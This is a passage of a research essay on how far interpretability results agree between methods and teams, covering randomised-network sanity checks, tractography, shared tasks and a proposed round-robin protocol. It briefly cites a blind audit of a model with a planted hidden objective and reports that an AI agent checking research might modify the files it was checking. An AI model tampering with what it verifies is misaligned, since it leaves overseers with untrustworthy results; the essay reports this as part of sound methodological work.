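Integrated gradients and gradient × input still showed a bird's outline after several groups of layers had been given random weights, and their ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. However, the correlation of the signed scores with their original values fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so their absolute scores partly reproduce the image, and two such methods can agree even when the network has learned nothing.

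Failing this test doesn't always discredit a method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to other methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparently significant brain activity from a standard analysis. The paper proposes running the same method on $B$ randomised copies of a network and calculating

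$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

$T_{\text{obs}}$ is the result on the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and $T_b$ is the result on copy $b$. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

In one experiment, probes used each layer of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the task was to predict parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. Much of the information about sentiment and parts of speech is already in the words themselves and survives random layers, so agreement among layers is poor evidence that training put it there.

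Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Heap and colleagues reported in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) that the autoencoders can find apparently interpretable features even in transformers with random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues instead held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, the restricted autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on reconstruction (0.79 against 0.85), interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). One of the restricted versions was not strictly random, because it let each feature's direction turn by up to 37 degrees during training.

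Four autoencoder designs were tested on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of the test, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. So if all four designs miss a feature, that is weak evidence that the feature isn't there.

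### False connections in a simulated brain

The closest to a full test of agreement between teams comes from brain imaging. Diffusion MRI shows the direction of nerve fibres at each point in the brain, and tractography software joins these directions into bundles. In *The challenge of mapping the human connectome based on diffusion tractography*, Maier-Hein, Neher and colleagues (2017) simulated a scan of a brain with 25 known bundles and invited research groups to reconstruct them. Twenty groups submitted 96 reconstructions.

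The average reconstruction contained 21 of the 25 true bundles and 88 false ones. Sixty-four bundles each appeared in a majority of the reconstructions, and 41 of those were false. Several false bundles appeared in 81% to 95% of the reconstructions.

Agreement still provided some evidence that a bundle was real. On average, 23% of the bundles in a single reconstruction were real, compared with 36% (23 of 64) of those that appeared in most reconstructions. These 64 bundles also included 23 of the 25 true ones, slightly more than the average reconstruction found. However, a bundle that appeared in most reconstructions was still more likely to be false than real.

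Maier-Hein and colleagues ran two tractography programs on the true fibre directions, without any noise, and still got an average of 102 false bundles, so poor data weren't the main cause. False bundles appear because local directions don't determine where a fibre goes. Two bundles that pass through the same narrow region have four ends, which can be paired in four false ways. This ambiguity affects every program, and many resolve it in the same wrong way.

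The simulation used true bundles designed with tractography, which may favour similar programs, and error rates in a real brain could differ. Some of the false bundles resemble ones anatomists have described in real brains, but they still count as errors because the simulated brain didn't contain them.

Circuit discovery may have a weakness similar to tractography's. Methods such as edge attribution patching (EAP) score edges one at a time and then assemble the highest-scoring ones into a circuit, much as tractography assembles bundles from local directions. If single-edge scores don't determine which edges work together, we can't find out by running more methods of this kind.

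### When agreement should raise confidence

Agreement is most convincing when methods estimate the same quantity in different ways. Adding a less accurate method of a different kind can therefore help more than adding another good method of the same kind. For example, averaging two methods whose errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of 0.8 gives an error variance of 0.9$\sigma^2$, while averaging one of them with a method whose errors are independent and have twice the variance gives 0.75$\sigma^2$.

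Methods with very different designs often measure different things. CD-T's errors, for example, may be fairly independent of EAP's, but the two methods don't estimate the same effect. Researchers can measure $r$ on several reference models and look for methods that share a measurand but have a low $r$.

They should also check how much two methods agree on randomised copies of the network. If the correlation between their scores is 0.7 on the trained network and 0.6 on the copies, most of the agreement does not depend on what the network learned. The same $p$-value formula works here, with the correlation between the two methods' scores as $T$.

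The last check is to test the circuit with an intervention that no method used to find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network in which two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A is perfectly faithful under zero ablation, and so is one with only B. If every method keeps whichever component comes first, they will all agree on A and miss B. Forcing B to 1 when the input is 0 exposes the mistake, because the full network then outputs 1 and the circuit with only A outputs 0.

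## A round robin for interpretability methods

No published study shows how much interpretability results vary from team to team. The closest are a few projects in which several teams worked on the same model or data.

### The BlackboxNLP shared task

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, is the closest precedent in subject. Arad and colleagues, who organised it, gave every team the same models, tasks and training prompts, and paired each prompt with a fixed counterfactual. The teams uploaded either a score for every edge or nine circuits, ranging from 0.1% to 50% of the model, with each edge marked as in or out. The organisers then tested the circuits on private prompts. For indirect object identification, these contained names that don't appear in the public data.

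The organisers ranked the methods but didn't compare one team's circuits with another's, and no team repeated another team's method. For example, Brunello and colleagues entered a method that scores whole paths through the model instead of single edges. On indirect object identification, its circuit performance ratio (higher is better) was 2.24 in gpt2-small but 0.35 in Qwen-2.5. The method may not suit Qwen-2.5, or the team may have had trouble running it there. A second team running the same method could have helped show which explanation was right.

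Two of the three teams also have results for only 3 of the 11 combinations of model and task, and no team has a result for the model with a planted circuit. Two organisers co-authored one team's entry, which a blind comparison should avoid. But all three teams submitted circuits for the same three combinations. If the uploaded files are still available, computing the overlap between these circuits would be an easy first step.

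### Seventy analyses of the same brain scans

A much larger example is the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (NARPS), which was designed to measure how much brain imaging results vary between analysis teams. *fMRI data of mixed gambles* reports that the organisers scanned 108 people while they decided whether to accept gambles. Seventy teams then analysed the scans and answered nine yes-or-no questions, each about whether a certain brain region was active.

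*The Failure of Blobology* reports that the share of teams that answered yes ranged from 6% to 84%, depending on the question. On a question with 37% yes answers, two teams picked at random would agree only 53% of the time.

The unthresholded maps behind these answers agreed much better. *Go Figure* reports that these maps correlated strongly across a large cluster of teams, although the regions above the teams' significance thresholds overlapped little. Most people who cite the study mention only the disagreement. Thresholds cause the same problem for circuits, so a round robin should collect the scores behind the circuits as well as the circuits themselves. Raw results also remain useful for longer. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* later reused the maps of 55 NARPS teams.

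*HCP Multi-Pipeline* notes that every team in NARPS used a different sequence of processing steps, so variation caused by the teams can't be separated from variation caused by their methods. A study in which each interpretability team used only its favourite method would have the same problem.

### Blind and joint tests of AI models

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic describe a blind exercise in which several teams examined one model with a planted objective. The organisers knew the objective, so they could mark each team right or wrong, as they could with a reference model. But because the exercise used only one model, we can't tell from it whether the same teams would succeed on another. Descriptions of an objective are also harder to compare than lists of edges.

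Government AI institutes have gone further towards repeating one another's tests, although they test models' behaviour rather than their internal workings. In a pilot, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran one model on two testing platforms. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third exercise, which had nine participants and covered AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

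In the part on fraud and data leaks, Singapore ran the main tests, once for each language and model, and most of the others helped translate the tasks and judge the results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) finds no record that Kenya, for example, ran any model itself. In the part on cybersecurity, the UK, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran the same baseline tests on two models, then each varied different settings. Their statistical analysis included the settings but no term for the institute, so it can't show how much the three institutes differed.

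The latest joint test is closer to a round robin. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe how the Singaporean and Korean institutes gave the same 12 office tasks to the same three models. One task was to arrange a meeting without revealing confidential notes. The institutes agreed on the tasks and the scoring criteria but built their testing software separately, partly to find out whether that would affect the findings. Each ran every task ten times per model. The table shows the share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe:

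| Tasks | Model | Run by Singapore | Run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea's six | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea's six | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

On this measure, five of the six pairs of results from the two institutes differ by less than five percentage points. The institutes therefore agree better than Baek and colleagues' conclusion that results are difficult to reproduce with independently built software would suggest. The sixth pair, for model B on Singapore's tasks, differs by about 2.6 standard errors. Almost all of that gap comes from correctness, because the model was fully safe in at least 59 of 60 runs at both institutes.

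Some of the smaller gaps come from how unfinished runs were counted. On Korea's tasks, Singapore excluded 17 runs that reached a limit before finishing, while Korea had none to exclude. If those runs counted as failures, Singapore's last three figures would be 20.0%, 33.3% and 16.7%, all within two percentage points of Korea's. Organisers therefore need to decide beforehand how to count unfinished runs.

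*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the network has since completed its first guidance on good practice. The guidance includes advice on how testers can generate and score a model's outputs so that evaluations are comparable. Interpretability needs similar rules for prompts, ablations and edges.

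### A proposed protocol

Nobody has run the protocol proposed below. Its numbers are starting points, and two teams should test them in a pilot first.

At least eight teams receive the same eight samples, each a model together with a task. The study has two arms:

- **Fixed method.** Every team runs EAP-IG, in the version that interpolates between inputs. Each team writes its own code from the same instructions, because teams that share a script count as one laboratory. Each also runs the organisers' code once, to check whether differences in hardware or software libraries matter.
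- **Own method.** Each team runs the method it prefers. It also runs the next team's method on two of the samples, with the last team taking the first team's. Two teams will then have tried every method, which was not the case in the shared task or NARPS.

Before anyone sees results, each team in the own-method arm states what its method estimates, including its baseline and its kind of ablation. The organisers can then predict which methods should agree if differences in definition explain the disagreement.

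### The samples

| Sample | What it is for |
|---|---|
| gpt2-small, indirect object identification | An ordinary model that researchers have studied closely |
| Qwen-2.5 (0.5B), indirect object identification | The same task in another model |
| Qwen-2.5 (0.5B), multiple choice | Another task in the same model |
| Reference model with one planted circuit | Accuracy |
| Reference model with two redundant circuits | Behaviour when more than one answer is correct |
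| Blind duplicate of the gpt2-small sample | Repeatability when teams don't know they are repeating |
| Blind duplicate of the one-circuit reference model | The same, with a known answer |
| gpt2-small with random weights | Agreement that has nothing to do with learning |

gpt2-small can't supply the second task. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, it answered 92% of the prompts for indirect object identification correctly but no more than 10% on any of their other tasks. Qwen-2.5 scored 99% on indirect object identification and 100% on multiple choice. The published multiple-choice set has only 260 questions, so the organisers would need to write more from the same template. They would also have to build the reference model with two circuits, because current training methods discourage backups.

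The organisers disguise the duplicates by shuffling the attention heads within each layer and renaming the model. This also makes it harder to copy the published circuit for gpt2-small. A determined team could still undo the shuffling by matching the weights to the public copy, so participants must agree not to try. Methods such as ACDC can return a different circuit when the heads change order, so the method's own variation, as measured from the duplicates, will include this effect.

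The randomised network can't do the task, so there is no behaviour for a circuit to recover, and teams return only their edge scores for it. One such network is enough to show that two methods agree suspiciously well, but a significance test needs about 20, so the organisers rerun each team's code on 19 more randomised copies.

### The measurand in writing

Mueller and colleagues stress that the counterfactual inputs and the output metric both help to define the task, so the organisers fix both in writing. For gpt2-small, the definition could read:

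- **Output:** the logit of the correct answer to the clean prompt minus the logit of the correct answer to its counterfactual.
- **Counterfactual inputs:** the same sentence with the other name repeated, supplied with every prompt.
- **Granularity:** edges between the input, attention heads, MLP layers and output, with a head's query, key and value inputs counted separately. This gives 32,491 edges.
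- **Effect of an edge:** the average fall in the output when the edge alone carries its value from the counterfactual prompt. A positive score means the edge supports the right answer.
- **Prompts:** all those that the organisers' generator can produce, with equal probability.
- **Circuit sizes:** the nine sizes from the shared task, with 1% of edges (325) as the main one, because chance overlap is negligible at that size.

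EAP-IG only approximates the effect of an edge, so the organisers also measure the effect directly by patching 50 edges chosen in advance. With 400 prompts, this takes 40,000 model runs, while patching every edge would take 26 million.

### Files and repeats

Every team receives a numbered list of edges and returns one file per run with a signed score for each edge. If a method only determines whether each edge is in the circuit, the team returns one circuit for each size instead. If a method can't score an edge, the team marks it as missing, because a zero would mean that the edge has no effect.

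A second file records the prompts, random seed, software versions, computing time, working hours and any departure from the instructions. It should also record the operators' experience, which is one source of variation listed in the title of a study of another brain-imaging technique, *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*.

In each arm, each team runs every sample four times, once on a set of 400 prompts common to all teams and three times on fresh sets of 400. On the common set, EAP-IG should give every team the same scores, so any spread must come from code, settings or mistakes. The fresh sets show how much the choice of prompts adds to that spread. More repeats would help little, since in the cybersecurity tests that Seah and colleagues describe, the uncertainty in the success rate fell little after about five attempts.

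### The number of teams

The precision of the between-team spread depends mainly on how many teams take part. Suppose the team averages follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variance $s^2$ calculated from $p$ teams then has its own variance:

$$\text{Var}(s^2) = \frac{2\sigma^4}{p-1}$$

Taking the square root and dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives a relative uncertainty of $\sqrt{2/(p-1)}$ for $s^2$. A small percentage error in $s^2$ causes half that percentage error in $s$, so

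$$\frac{u(s)}{\sigma} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{p-1}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(p-1)}}$$

| Teams | Relative uncertainty of the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 35% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 51 | 10% |

The two institutes in the Singapore–Korea test and the three teams in the shared task are at the top of this table. With eight teams, the standard error of the estimated standard deviation is about 27%, but the 95% interval for the true value is asymmetric, running from 0.66 to 2.04 times the estimate. These figures leave out the noise in each team's average, which makes the estimate of the real differences between teams somewhat less precise.

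Eight teams are therefore enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. For a single quantity, the true spread would have to be about 2.7 times as large in the own-method arm as in the fixed-method arm for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting even eight teams may be difficult, since the shared task attracted three teams for circuits and one for its other track.

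### The analysis plan

The organisers publish their analysis plan before they send out the samples:

1. Check the files and ask teams about any extreme results. Correct errors that have a known cause, keep the rest, and report unfinished runs separately.
2. In the fixed-method arm, estimate the repeatability and reproducibility of the 50 edge scores and of each circuit's faithfulness, using ISO's variance formulas. Compare the scores with the patching results.
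3. In both arms, compare the overlap between circuits from the same team with the overlap between circuits from different teams, at equal sizes and alongside the chance value.
4. In the own-method arm, compare the gaps between methods with each method's own variation between prompt sets. Use the methods that two teams ran to estimate how much of each gap comes from the team.
5. Test every team's circuit with the same ablation on fresh prompts. Then delete it from the full model to find out whether the model can do the task without it.
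6. On the reference models, count the planted edges that each method finds and measure how far the methods make the same mistakes.
7. On the randomised networks, measure how far the methods' scores agree, and compare this with their agreement on the trained model.

The organisers calculate a consensus value only for quantities that the methods define in the same way, with an estimator named in the plan.

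### The cost

Each arm requires 256 runs (eight teams, eight samples and four runs each). Each team also repeats another team's method three times on two samples, which adds 48 runs, for a total of 560. The fixed-method arm needs little computation. With ten interpolation steps, its 256 runs take about a million gradient computations, mostly on small networks. Some methods in the other arm, such as ACDC and learned masks, will need far more computation.

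People's time will probably cost more than computing. In *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), experts checked 30 pieces of interpretability research by rerunning the code and testing whether the findings generalised, taking 2.2 hours per piece on average. At that rate, checking one submission per team in each arm would take about 35 hours, and writing and debugging the code would take much longer. More than 90% of the 30 pieces had at least one reproducibility problem, often because of missing packages or mismatched array shapes, so the organisers should expect many first submissions to fail.

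### AI agents as operators

AI agents could do much of this work. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a system of agents that can run 32 interpretability methods, and tested it by having it reproduce 16 published papers. With agents, a study could repeat a method dozens of times instead of three.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, ran something close to a fixed-method arm with AI operators. Four language models followed the same procedure to explain 84 circuits with known answers, by observing each component, forming a hypothesis and testing it. Their results varied widely:

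| Measure | Lowest of the four | Highest of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Components given the right role | 67% | 79% |
| Tasks identified correctly | 25% | 83% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% |

The operator therefore mattered a great deal, even with a fixed procedure. Newer models will probably make fewer coding errors. But the study scored each model against the right answers and didn't measure how often the models made the same mistakes, which the organizers of a round robin would need to know.

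Repeated runs don't replace independent teams. If four different models each ran a method 20 times, the 80 runs would give the repeatability standard deviation to within about 8%, but the spread between models would still have an uncertainty of 41%, because there are only four of them. A study whose agents all use one model can't estimate the spread between models at all. *Mechanist* uses separate agents to propose hypotheses, run experiments, verify results and revise the work. In its case studies, all four agents run on Claude Opus 4.7, so they count as one operator, although a different model, GPT-5.4, also reviews the work.

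Agents built on the same model may all misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, and their agreement would then make a method look more reproducible than it is. Even models from different developers have learned from much of the same public code, so the organisers should use the reference models to check whether agents built on different developers' models make less correlated errors than agents built on one model.

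Bai and colleagues describe an error that repeats didn't remove. One agent reported a score of 0.66 for a circuit. A second agent redid the work and found an overlapping circuit but a score of 0.72, and the discrepancy appeared in all three of its runs. The first agent had calculated its score on only some of the examples. Repeating its procedure would have given the same wrong score, but a list of the prompts it used would have exposed the problem.

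Agents may also recall a published circuit instead of finding it, which is why Khan and colleagues left out indirect object identification. Shuffled heads and unpublished reference models reduce this risk. Agents also should not have permission to change the sample files, since Bai and colleagues found during development that their agent might modify the files it was checking.

In this protocol, a team may use agents for as many repeats as it likes but still counts as one team. The organisers analyse all-agent teams separately and group those that use the same model.

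### What each view predicts

The four views of disagreement predict different results, mostly in the own-method arm. All four are consistent with close agreement in the fixed-method arm if the instructions are clear. EAP-IG gives each edge a single score whether or not other circuits would work equally well, so agreement in this arm can't show that a task has only one circuit. Several views could be right. For example, noise might explain the gaps between closely related methods, and differences in definition might explain the rest.

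| View | Every team runs EAP-IG | Each team runs its own method | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement is measurement error | Teams differ only modestly once they correct mistakes, and more prompts shrink the remaining spread | Methods differ by little more than their own variation, or by a constant amount | Gaps between methods that persist with more prompts and change from sample to sample |
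| Methods answer different questions | Teams agree closely, because they all use one definition | Results cluster by baseline and ablation, and methods with matching definitions agree | Methods with matching definitions disagree as much as the others, even with many prompts |
| A task has no single circuit | Teams agree on the scores, which doesn't show that the circuit is unique | Circuits overlap little but work on the same fresh prompts, and methods find different circuits in the two-circuit reference model | Unrelated methods find nearly the same edges in ordinary models, and new searches find no other circuit that works |
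| Methods should be tested on known mechanisms | Teams can agree closely and still miss planted edges | Accuracy on reference models predicts which methods do well on ordinary models, and agreement predicts it poorly | Methods rank differently on reference and ordinary models, or agreement identifies the planted edges reliably |
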